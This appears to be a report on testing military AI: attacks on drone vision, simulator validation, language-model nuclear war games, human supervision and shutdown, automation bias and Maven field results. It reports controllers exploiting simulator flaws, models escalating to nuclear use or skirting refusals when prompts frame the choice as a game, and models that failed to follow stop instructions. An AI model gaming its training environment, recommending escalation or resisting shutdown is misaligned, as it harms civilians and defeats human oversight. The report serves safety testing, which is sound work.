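Laboratory attackers usually have the model's parameters, unlimited attempts and control over the camera and the light. Soldiers trying to fool a drone may not know what software it runs or ever learn whether their camouflage worked. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) acknowledges that laboratory findings therefore may not carry over to real operations. The road-sign tests support this, since nearly all of the attacks failed when the attackers had no access to the cars' software. Military systems may also carry several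 kinds of sensor, and a printed pattern that fools an ordinary camera may not fool a thermal one.

But an enemy may have more access than this suggests. The White House has told agencies to adapt commercial and open-source AI. If a military builds on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, the enemy can download the same model and use it to design attacks. These attacks don't always work on the military's fine-tuned version, but they give the enemy a starting point.

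An enemy may learn even more from captured equipment. A drone that can finish its mission without a radio link has to carry its model on board. Some of these drones will crash in enemy territory, and if the enemy can get past the memory's protection, it has the exact model, as a laboratory attacker does. It can also keep trying to fool the drones for months and watch which of its vehicles get hit.

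DARPA plans to give SABER's red team four levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to essentially none, so the exercises should help to settle how much access matters. Until those results are available, it would be sensible for testers to report a separate result for each level. The no-access result is no longer a safe guide once the enemy has an intact drone, so a force that loses drones every week should plan around the full-access result.

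## Simulations and war games

Some conditions a military system must handle are too rare, dangerous or secret to stage outdoors. Testers cannot fire missiles past a crowded airport to see whether an air-defence program avoids shooting at airliners, and a force that practises its best jamming in the open reveals it to anyone listening. Testers therefore build simulations, programs that compute what a system's sensors would receive and what effects its actions would have. The US military tested its F-35 fighter partly this way because it could not assemble enough modern air defences on a range. Building and checking the simulator took so long that pilots finished the 64 planned missions only in September 2023, years late.

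A drone's software can fly a million simulated missions without risking an aircraft. If none fails, the zero-failure rule excludes a failure rate above about 3 in a million, but only for a simulated drone in simulated weather. To claim anything about the real drone, testers have to validate the simulator by comparing its predictions with live trials.

### Checking a simulator against live trials

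Testers should write down the simulator's predictions before the live trials, so that nobody can adjust the simulator to fit the results. Suppose the simulator predicts that a drone will hit its target 90% of the time, and the drone hits 14 times in 20 live attempts. If the prediction were right, 14 or fewer hits would happen only about 1% of the time, so the simulator is probably wrong. Sixteen hits wouldn't be enough to reject the prediction or to confirm it, because they are compatible with any true hit rate from about 56% to 94%.

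Checking a simulator against physical measurements reveals more than checking it against hits and misses, because one flight produces thousands of readings of speed, height and position. For example, a simulator that correctly predicted a hit but put the approach path 30 metres off was right by luck.

Combining simulated and live trials can also give a better estimate than either alone. Suppose 10,000 simulated missions give a success rate of 92%. The testers fly 50 live missions and rerun each one in the simulator under that day's conditions. The simulator predicts 45 successes, but four of those missions fail in live flight, and the other five fail as predicted. The simulator therefore overestimates the success rate by about 8 percentage points, and the corrected rate is 84%. The margin of error is about 8 points, compared with 11 points for the 50 live missions alone. The margin is smaller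 because the simulated and live results match in 46 of the 50 missions. If they matched no more often than chance, the combined estimate would be worse than using the live missions alone.

The correction holds only for conditions like those of the live missions. A developer should therefore state the conditions in which people may trust the simulator, for example in daylight, in winds of up to 10 metres per second and without jamming. Simulators are attractive because they can reproduce rare and dangerous conditions, but those are also the conditions in which their accuracy is hardest to check. Testers can partly validate a simulator by checking pieces separately, such as a radio's response to jamming inside a shielded chamber, but the pieces may interact in ways that only a live trial would reveal.

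### Controllers that exploit the simulator

Errors in a simulator's physics matter more for a learned controller than for a human pilot, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including behaviour that exploits those errors. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated players at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The simulator let players push themselves along even when their feet were off the ground, and the box moved with them, but a real robot could not move a box this way.

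That trick is easy to spot on video, but a drone that relies on a slight error in the simulated air resistance would seem to fly well until it was flown outdoors. Developers can guard against this by running the controller in a second simulator that another team wrote independently, since the two are unlikely to share the same error. They can also vary the simulated mass, wind and delays throughout training, so that the controller can't depend on one exact set of values.

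A simulator can also model physics accurately but give the AI information it might not have in a real aircraft. In 2020 an AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulated dogfight contest run by DARPA. The AI always knew exactly where its opponent was, which a real aircraft's sensors cannot guarantee. The contest was therefore better evidence of the AI's skill at manoeuvring than of its ability to find an enemy, for which it was poor evidence. DARPA needed the later X-62A flights to learn how such controllers perform in the air.

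The gap can even change which option looks best, as it did in Woo and Lee's tests of patterns for hiding cars.

### Crises played by language models

In a war game, players act as leaders or commanders in an invented conflict, and umpires or fixed rules determine the result of each move. Militaries use such games to study how people decide under pressure. Researchers now let language models play too, to learn what a model might advise in a crisis. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that there are no nuclear wars between states to observe, so nobody can validate a nuclear war game as they would a flight simulator. A game can still reveal things a model is capable of doing, because the model is real even though the conflict is invented.

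The best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), used models from 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. It simulated eight nations over 14 days, with the same language model playing all eight. Each day a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. Five models each ran ten times in each of three scenarios, for a total of 150 games. Each action changed an escalation score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike.

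All five models escalated at the start. GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 in the scenario that began without a conflict. The other averages also ended higher than they began, but most of the increases could have been chance. The scores depend on how actions are weighted, and a nation that makes five peaceful gestures and one non-violent escalation still scores +2. The number of nuclear strikes doesn't depend on the weights. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. In the scenario without a conflict, nuclear strikes made up 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions, or an average of 1.2 strikes per game. A version of GPT-4 without safety training averaged about 20.

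Rivera and colleagues also tried seven changes to the set-up, such as telling the models that the game was only a simulation. None significantly changed the average escalation score, although ten games per version were enough to detect only large effects. Removing the nations' goals did significantly reduce GPT-3.5's violent and nuclear actions. The study is good evidence that some models of that time could start a nuclear war without provocation, and that safety training made this much rarer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment with similar results for 12 later models, but those models are also outdated now.

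*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) added the human comparison that Rivera and colleagues lacked. Language models and national-security experts responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. These results support the narrow conclusion that those models were poor substitutes for experts in that crisis.

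### Nuclear use in 20 games out of 21

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) attracted far more attention. Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each a value that the models couldn't see, such as 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war.

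In 95% of the games at least one side reached 450, and in 76% at least one side reached 850, a threat to destroy major cities. The table gives each model's results as a share of its own appearances, with a game against itself counted as two appearances.

| Model | Reached 450 (limited nuclear strike) | Reached 850 (threat to cities) | Reached 1,000 (strategic nuclear war) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
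| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

A model deliberately chose strategic nuclear war only once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had picked a lower option, and the game's accident rule, which occasionally raised a nuclear-level move by up to three steps, did the rest of the escalation. The 95% figure may also slightly overstate the use of nuclear weapons, because two of the options above 450 are threats, and an accident could turn a threat into a strike. Still, no model picked any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side.

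The rules explain much of this. Each turn, the side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a side with enough territory won. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. In one scenario, both players were told that the enemy was about to launch and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". The only deliberate choice of strategic war came in that scenario, where restraint would have gone against the briefing.

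Deadlines had a large effect. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one of its six appearances in open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the effects of the two can't be fully separated. Even so, a tester who saw only the open-ended games would have badly misjudged the model.

These games show that models from late 2025 could reason their way to nuclear use when the rules rewarded it. They don't measure how often the same models would recommend it to a real government. No humans played, so the games also can't support a *New York Post* headline calling the models more willing to start a nuclear war "than human counterparts".

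### Later studies and the effect of wording

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected similar results from their own game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. In the first version, the models set their own goals and avoided war, and they avoided it again when Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times, and their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they don't know which difference from Payne's games mattered. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes model-run games in which nuclear use was usually limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining, whereas every contest in Payne's games had a winner.

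*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, tested models on single recommendations instead of a game. It used 151 expert-written scenarios and eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers changed the country that the model advised and added sentences about the danger, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each model every prompt five times and collected about 380,000 answers. Half of the scenarios were crises in which the model could do nothing, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten to use nuclear weapons, or use nuclear weapons. The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% to 23% of answers, but chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2%.

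All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an officer who asked once could get either recommendation. Gemini was the most consistent model but also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

The models' choices depended more on which country they were advising than on the threat it faced. They chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points, and the increase was significant for only three models. Some differences between countries may be sensible, since their nuclear policies differ. Jensen and colleagues had no expert answers for comparison, so their results can be used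 to rank these models and measure their consistency, but not to identify wrong answers.

Other experiments also found that the prompt had large effects. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues gave nine models the same crisis, with nine rounds of history already fixed, and changed only the language. They report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, so the researchers presented the choice as a move in an academic game. A war game may therefore bypass refusals that a real user would meet. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports that eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, all escalated more in a game about Greenland when the prompt primed them for coercion.

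### Whether the games are a warning

Panda and Reddie argue that a game between language models can teach us about language models but very little about how people would fight. They don't find the escalation surprising, because models learn from classic texts on nuclear strategy, which are about threats and resolve, and from governments' statements, which exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in order to deter enemies. League and Dawson's results suggest that the goals in the game matter more than the training texts, but they did too few runs to be sure.

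AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the games test AI in a role no government will give it. Leaders don't want to hand over the most important decision of their lives, and American law and an understanding between the United States and China also favour human control. Most military AI does support work such as logistics and medicine. In combat, armed forces want AI mainly to find and strike moving targets quickly, but they usually choose nuclear targets in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from China's armed forces found none for nuclear decisions.

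This argument is strong against scenarios in which a model has launch authority, but weaker against worries about a model's advice, because a model can influence a decision without making it. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that present systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. The two sides are closer than their headlines suggest, since AI Frontiers also argues that the real danger is AI misleading or rushing the people in charge.

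*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) describes a recent incident that fits that concern. It recounts a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report. The intelligence report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military prepared to intercept the ship by force. The model had no authority, and its failure was a false report rather than a tendency to escalate. None of these games would have detected that failure.

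The critics are right that the prompts drive much of the escalation, but this is not very reassuring, because a real headquarters would give its software an objective and often a deadline, the conditions under which League and Dawson's players and GPT-5.2 became dangerous. Software whose recommendations depend on how a tired officer words the question is a problem even if its average answer is moderate.

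Researchers could settle some of this with small experiments. They could run one crisis in four versions, varying whether the model is assigned a goal and whether it picks moves from a menu or chooses freely. About 20 games of each version would usually be enough to distinguish a 95% rate of nuclear use from a 50% rate. Having human experts play under the same rules would show how much of the escalation comes from the rules. Rivera and colleagues also suggest pausing a game just before a dangerous move and rerunning that moment many times, which would show whether the move reflects a steady tendency or an unlucky choice.

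Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that open-ended war games should be used only to stress-test models that influence decisions, and that their results should stay out of military planning unless an auditable safety case supports that use. One concern is that a language model acting as umpire as well as player influences both what a country attempts and whether the attempt works. In Rivera and colleagues' games, GPT-3.5 described the consequences of every move, so it was in effect an unvalidated part of the simulator. Testers could at least have several different models and a human umpire judge the same moves, and check whether the war still breaks out.

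## Tests of human supervision and shutdown

Militaries usually promise that a person will supervise their AI and can stop it. Testers can check this promise by giving trained operators a working system, making something go wrong, and measuring how often the operators stop the system in time.

### The time available to intervene

Stopping a system takes five steps. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do, and send a command, and then the command has to take effect. Supervision works only if

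t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(send) + t(effect) < t(harm),

where t(harm) is the time from the first sign of trouble until the damage is done.

Suppose a drone turns towards the wrong vehicle 30 seconds before impact. Its operator notices after 8 seconds, takes 6 to understand what is happening and 5 to decide, and the command takes 1 second to send and 2 to take effect. The total is 22 seconds, so the operator stops the strike with 8 seconds to spare. If the operator is watching four drones and takes 20 seconds to notice, the total is 34 seconds and the command comes too late.

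Testers should report the share of shutdown attempts that succeed within the time limit. If the limit is 30 seconds, an average of 22 seconds isn't good enough when one attempt in ten takes more than 30. Testers should also time each step separately, because a faster radio link won't help if the delay comes from an operator looking at another screen.

In their review of agentic systems, Richard and colleagues cite studies of remote supervision in which the time available was one of the best predictors of whether a person could take over successfully, often better than experience. They also note that automation that works well lightens the routine workload, but people who have only been watching notice failures later and need time to work out what the system is doing. A fair test should include failures that come without warning after hours of normal operation, because operators who expect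 a failure in the next minute will do much better than they would on a quiet night shift.

With a fixed number of reviewers, the more recommendations a decision-support system makes, the less time there is to check each one. Kane and Chaudhry report that American intelligence officials want to use Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour. One reviewer would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, and twenty reviewers dividing the work would have 72 seconds. In that time they would have to identify the target, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military need, and get a legal review, all of which American targeting doctrine requires before a commander approves a strike. If these checks take one person five minutes per decision, the headquarters would need 84 reviewers.

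Even 84 would be too few in practice, because people take breaks and recommendations arrive in bursts. A team that needs every second of the hour to keep up can clear a backlog only by checking less carefully.

### Experiments on automation bias

Even people who have enough time may not use it well. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how readily people defer to AI on a military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, participants judged ten partly hidden aircraft, seeing each for 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

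People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

The rise is better supported than the fall. The 16% figure appears to apply to someone with the maximum possible score of 1, but nobody in the survey scored above 0.86. At that score, the published coefficients give about 19%. Switching is also an imperfect measure of bias, because people who switch from a wrong answer to a right one have used the advice well. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had little reason to trust their own judgement.

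*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI's advice was wrong and participants could see enough of the aircraft to check it, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while this description made almost no difference to the comparison group.

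This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training caused the difference in bias. The cadets were better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52%. The difference in bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the surveys were three years apart, and ChatGPT came out in between. The cadets were also not experienced officers, and none of them was tired or under fire.

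Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of the trials counted. That figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include people who had already identified the aircraft correctly and had nothing to change. But rejecting correct advice can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after disregarding correct information from the ship's combat system.

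Experiments with doctors show larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A real product would probably be wrong less often, but the early run of good advice resembles a military system working well for months before it is used in unfamiliar conditions.

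Advice from a language model can improve people's decisions on average and still cause some errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then with a model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

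Physicians were more likely to abandon a correct answer when they thought a cited source supported the model's wrong one. They kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none of the cited sources supported the model. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so the cases with convincing sources may have been harder. Still, an intelligence analyst faces the same danger when a false claim comes with a link to a real report.

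*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of this kind use written cases. A military headquarters gets its information piecemeal, some of it from an enemy trying to deceive it. So although the medical results are good evidence that skilled people defer to wrong advice, we can't use them to predict how often a particular military staff would do so.

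### What training and better displays achieve

A short course on AI does not prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians received unaltered advice and scored 84.9%. The others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores in those three cases fell by about 28 points. The physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, while a team of twenty people handling 1,000 recommendations an hour would have 1.2 minutes for each.

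The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a brief introduction could instead make complete beginners defer more to AI. To test this, a military could randomly assign half of its new operators to practise on a system that makes mistakes and afterwards shows them which ones they missed, then compare the two groups.

Changing the display has shown some benefit. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, in which the model's advice again contained errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's usual accuracy and, for each case, a score and a red, amber or green light based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, although the uncertainty range is 1.4 to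 13.9 points. If all the models share a weakness, the display could show a green light next to a wrong answer, which may be worse than showing no light.

Explanations are less dependable. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a study by Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when visual explanations accompanied it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, and that people defer more when advice is harder to check. Putting the original drone footage one click away may therefore help more than having the software explain its choice in writing.

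### Planting known errors

The Pakistani trial used a method that militaries can apply to their own staff. Testers insert recommendations they know to be wrong among the usual ones and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security does something similar when software adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. They stop 30, and 20 get through. Testers also have to count the correct recommendations that reviewers reject, because reviewers could catch 60% of the errors by rejecting 60% of all recommendations at random.

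| Reviewers | Errors caught, out of 50 | Correct ones rejected, out of 950 | Errors among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Check each one | 30 | 95 | 20 of 875 (2.3%) |
| Reject 60% at random | 30 | 570 | 20 of 400 (5%) |

The reviewers in the middle row more than halve the error rate but also reject a tenth of the good recommendations. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the task. Delaying a strike on a parked lorry may do little harm, while ignoring a correct warning of an incoming missile could be fatal.

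A second reviewer could help. If two people each catch 60% of errors independently, only 8 of the 50 get past both. But some errors are hard for everyone, and the second reviewer may relax knowing that a colleague has already looked. If 20 people handle 1,000 recommendations an hour, checking each one twice also cuts the time per check from 72 seconds to 36. Testers can try both single and double review to see which lets fewer errors through.

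The planted errors should resemble the mistakes the system really makes, which may be harder to spot than a tank in a lake. One example is a plausible vehicle on the wrong road. In some tests, the system should fail to flag a real threat to see whether anyone notices, since people can also rely on software too much by assuming that no alarm means no danger. Kahn and colleagues could not test for this, because their participants always answered before any advice appeared.

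The rate of planted errors also matters. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an update cuts the number of wrong recommendations from 50 to 10 per 1,000, and reviewers, now less watchful, catch 20% of them instead of 60%. Eight errors get through instead of 20, so the system is safer overall even though the reviewers are worse at catching errors. But the reviewers would offer little protection if the software suddenly deteriorated. A test with errors in half of the cases, as in the medical trials, would probably overestimate how alert these reviewers are.

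Tests with realistic error rates need to be long. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their 60% catch rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes about 370 planted errors, which requires 7,400 recommendations if 5% are wrong. Testers also need many reviewers, since one careful officer may not be representative of the rest of the staff.

Planting errors during real operations would give the most realistic results, but a fake target must never lead to a real strike. Testers would need a separate lock that prevents anyone from acting on a planted recommendation, and they would have to test the lock first. For weapons, it is safer to start with exercises.

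### Safeguard or formality

People disagree about how much protection a human approver provides. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Kane and Chaudhry argue that review stops working as a check when a machine produces recommendations faster than people can evaluate them. They cite disputed reports of 20-second reviews of targets proposed by Israel's Lavender system, as well as the Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

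By contrast, the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study corrected nearly five times as many answers as they made wrong. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer about 65% of the time. The West Point cadets rarely followed bad advice. A reviewer may also know something that isn't in the software's data, such as that a friendly unit moved into the village an hour ago.

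Both sides could be right about different headquarters, and approval records won't show which side is right about a particular one. If officers approve 98% of recommendations, the software may be right 98% of the time and the officers may be catching every error, or they may be approving nearly everything unread. Richard and colleagues note that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine, so they recommend recording every rejection and the reason for it. Planting errors among the recommendations is a clearer test, because attentive officers will catch many of them and inattentive ones will miss most.

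Human approval is most dangerous when planners overestimate how well it works. Planners who expect reviewers to catch 95% of errors might accept software that gets 50 of every 1,000 recommendations wrong, since only two or three errors would get through. If reviewers catch only 60%, 20 get through. Planners should therefore rely on human approval only to the extent that tests at the real pace of work have shown that reviewers catch errors.

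The tests should also use the unit's real orders. Kahn and colleagues warn that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, staff will make errors even when no individual is biased. An officer with a quota of approvals to meet may catch fewer errors than the same officer would in a laboratory.

### Whether the machine stops

Once an operator sends the command to stop, stopping depends on the machine. In a civilian example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

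That may be fast enough for a computing job, but in 35 seconds a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 700 metres, and software that makes 1,000 recommendations an hour makes about ten more. The 35 seconds are counted from the order, so they don't include the time someone needs to notice a problem, understand it and decide what to do.

Under the zero-failure rule, testers need 299 halts in a row within a stated time limit to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of halts take longer. The tests should include difficult conditions, such as an overloaded network or an agent that has started several helpers. Testers also have to check the effects that remain after a halt. Stopping a model's output doesn't recall a message it has already sent, and an agent stopped halfway through a task may leave a gap in the air defences, as in the earlier example of the two radars.

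Some models have failed to follow stop instructions in tests, so shutdown should not depend on the model following them. A separate program can cut off the model's tools or power, and testers can check that this works even when the model keeps trying to act.

An enemy can also target a drone's stop command. If drones obey any stop signal they receive, an enemy who learns to imitate the signal can ground the whole fleet. Requiring elaborate proof of who sent the signal makes this harder, but a genuine command may then fail on a weak communications link. A red team should therefore try both to forge stop commands and to block real ones.

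An enemy can most easily block a human supervisor's commands, including shutdown, by jamming the radio link, so designers have to decide in advance what a drone does when it loses contact, and every option has drawbacks.

| When the link is lost, the drone | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Continues its mission | Jamming doesn't save the target | Nobody can call off the strike |
| Circles and waits | The operator may regain control | It uses up fuel and is easier to shoot down |
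| Returns to base | The force keeps the drone | Jamming defeats the mission |
| Lands at once | It stops flying without supervision | The enemy may capture it and its software |

The best response to losing contact can change during a flight. A drone that is still searching might return to base, while one with an approved target might continue for a limited time. If approval expires 60 seconds after the last contact, the drone gives up the attack within that time. Simple code outside the AI can enforce this limit. A shorter limit gives people more control but makes the drone abandon more missions when hills block the signal.

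Testers should cut the radio link to the drone at every stage of the mission, including the last seconds before a strike. They should also test partial failures. An operator may still receive video after commands have stopped getting through, and so believe the drone is under control. A jammer may block satellite navigation along with the radio, so a drone programmed to return to base may be unable to find it.

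## Field trials and use in combat

A drone crew at the front may have to deal with a jammed radio, hidden vehicles and lack of sleep at the same time. A system that works under each of these conditions in separate tests can still fail when they occur together, so armed forces also run operational tests of complete systems in the field.

Suppose a developer tests a drone's image recogniser on 1,000 stored photographs, and it labels 90% correctly. Operational testers might instead lend the drone to an ordinary regiment, hide some vehicles under nets, jam the radio, and count how often the crew reports the right vehicle in time for someone to attack it. Suppose the recogniser is right 90% of the time, the radio link works 80% of the time, and the crew acts quickly enough 85% of the time. If these are independent, the mission succeeds only about 61% of the time, even though each one works at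 least 80% of the time.

Operational testing also changes who judges the system. A developer chooses the test conditions and wants the product to pass, so the Pentagon has a separate office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which reports to Congress. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, points out that "hardware and software alone cannot accomplish missions". Because the forces plan to use AI extensively, the office considers measuring operators' workload, fatigue and frustration more important than ever, and says surveys are often the only way to do it. But an officer who approves every recommendation unread may report a light workload and no frustration, so testers should also plant known errors in the recommendations.

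The office also asks for "significant and sustained investments" in test ranges and equipment, partly so that testers can imitate enemy systems that use AI. It wants to shrink or even abolish the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational tests, and to use data from early versions that troops are already operating. This would give testers much more data, but a contractor's data come from conditions the contractor chose, and troops who use an early version are exposed to any faults it still has.

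### Maven against human analysts

The best-known field results for military AI come from Maven. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses its history, on which Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, has written a book. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, because analysts who stared at screens all day were missing a lot. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, a platform from Palantir that merges about 179 data streams, suggests targets and recommends weapons.

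The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop the platform in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* presents as a good example of soldiers and technology companies working together. The exercises began in late 2020 and ran to at least ten rounds, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a trial from that summer. A program picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite pictures and prompted soldiers to confirm it. When they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The trial showed that the parts could work together, but because the tank wasn't hidden or moving, it didn't show that they would find an enemy.

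The corps also found that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for its own analysts. In August 2026, Kane and Chaudhry described these as the most recent public test results, but the figures are at least two years old. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, traces them to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report and adds that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

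Neither article gives the number of images, so the gap is hard to judge. If Maven and the analysts each labelled 100 images, the 24-point gap would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so the analysts were almost certainly better. With 20 images each, the margin would be about 27 points and the gap could be chance. The figures also cover only object recognition, and the platform has since added language models, so the 60% is not a measure of Maven's accuracy today.

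Even a large gap in accuracy wouldn't settle whether to use the software, because software is much faster. Suppose an analyst examines 50 pictures an hour and the software examines 50,000. At these accuracies, the analyst gets 42 right, while the software gets 30,000 right and 20,000 wrong. The software's results could be very useful for deciding where analysts should look first, but they could be disastrous if used as a list of targets to bomb.

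Results also depend heavily on location. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had only a 30% rate in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, snow and tanks with their turrets blown off caused errors. Correcting this distribution shift takes work, since a single algorithm might need 10,000 labelled images. Manson told Bateman that in early 2022 American staff supporting Ukraine gathered new satellite pictures and had technology companies retrain the models overnight.

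A model may report high confidence even when it performs poorly. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, whom Livingstone quotes, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. If officers had checked only the outputs with low confidence scores, they would have missed most of the errors. Testers should therefore compare a model's confidence with its accuracy in every new place, and they can use the same trials to do so.

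An accuracy figure may also fail to show whether people will find the software tolerable to use. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that Maven's first algorithm was about 80% accurate a week after its combat trials began in the Middle East. But Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, interviewed Manson about another early trial, in Somalia, where the analysts soon stopped using the software. It judged each frame of video separately, so the boxes it drew around objects flickered on and off. In ordinary video, at 25 frames a second, a recogniser that finds an object in 80% of frames misses it five times a second. The project sent someone to work beside the analysts and adjust the display, and they started using it again. A developer who scored the model on still pictures could have missed this problem.

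### Failures in exercises

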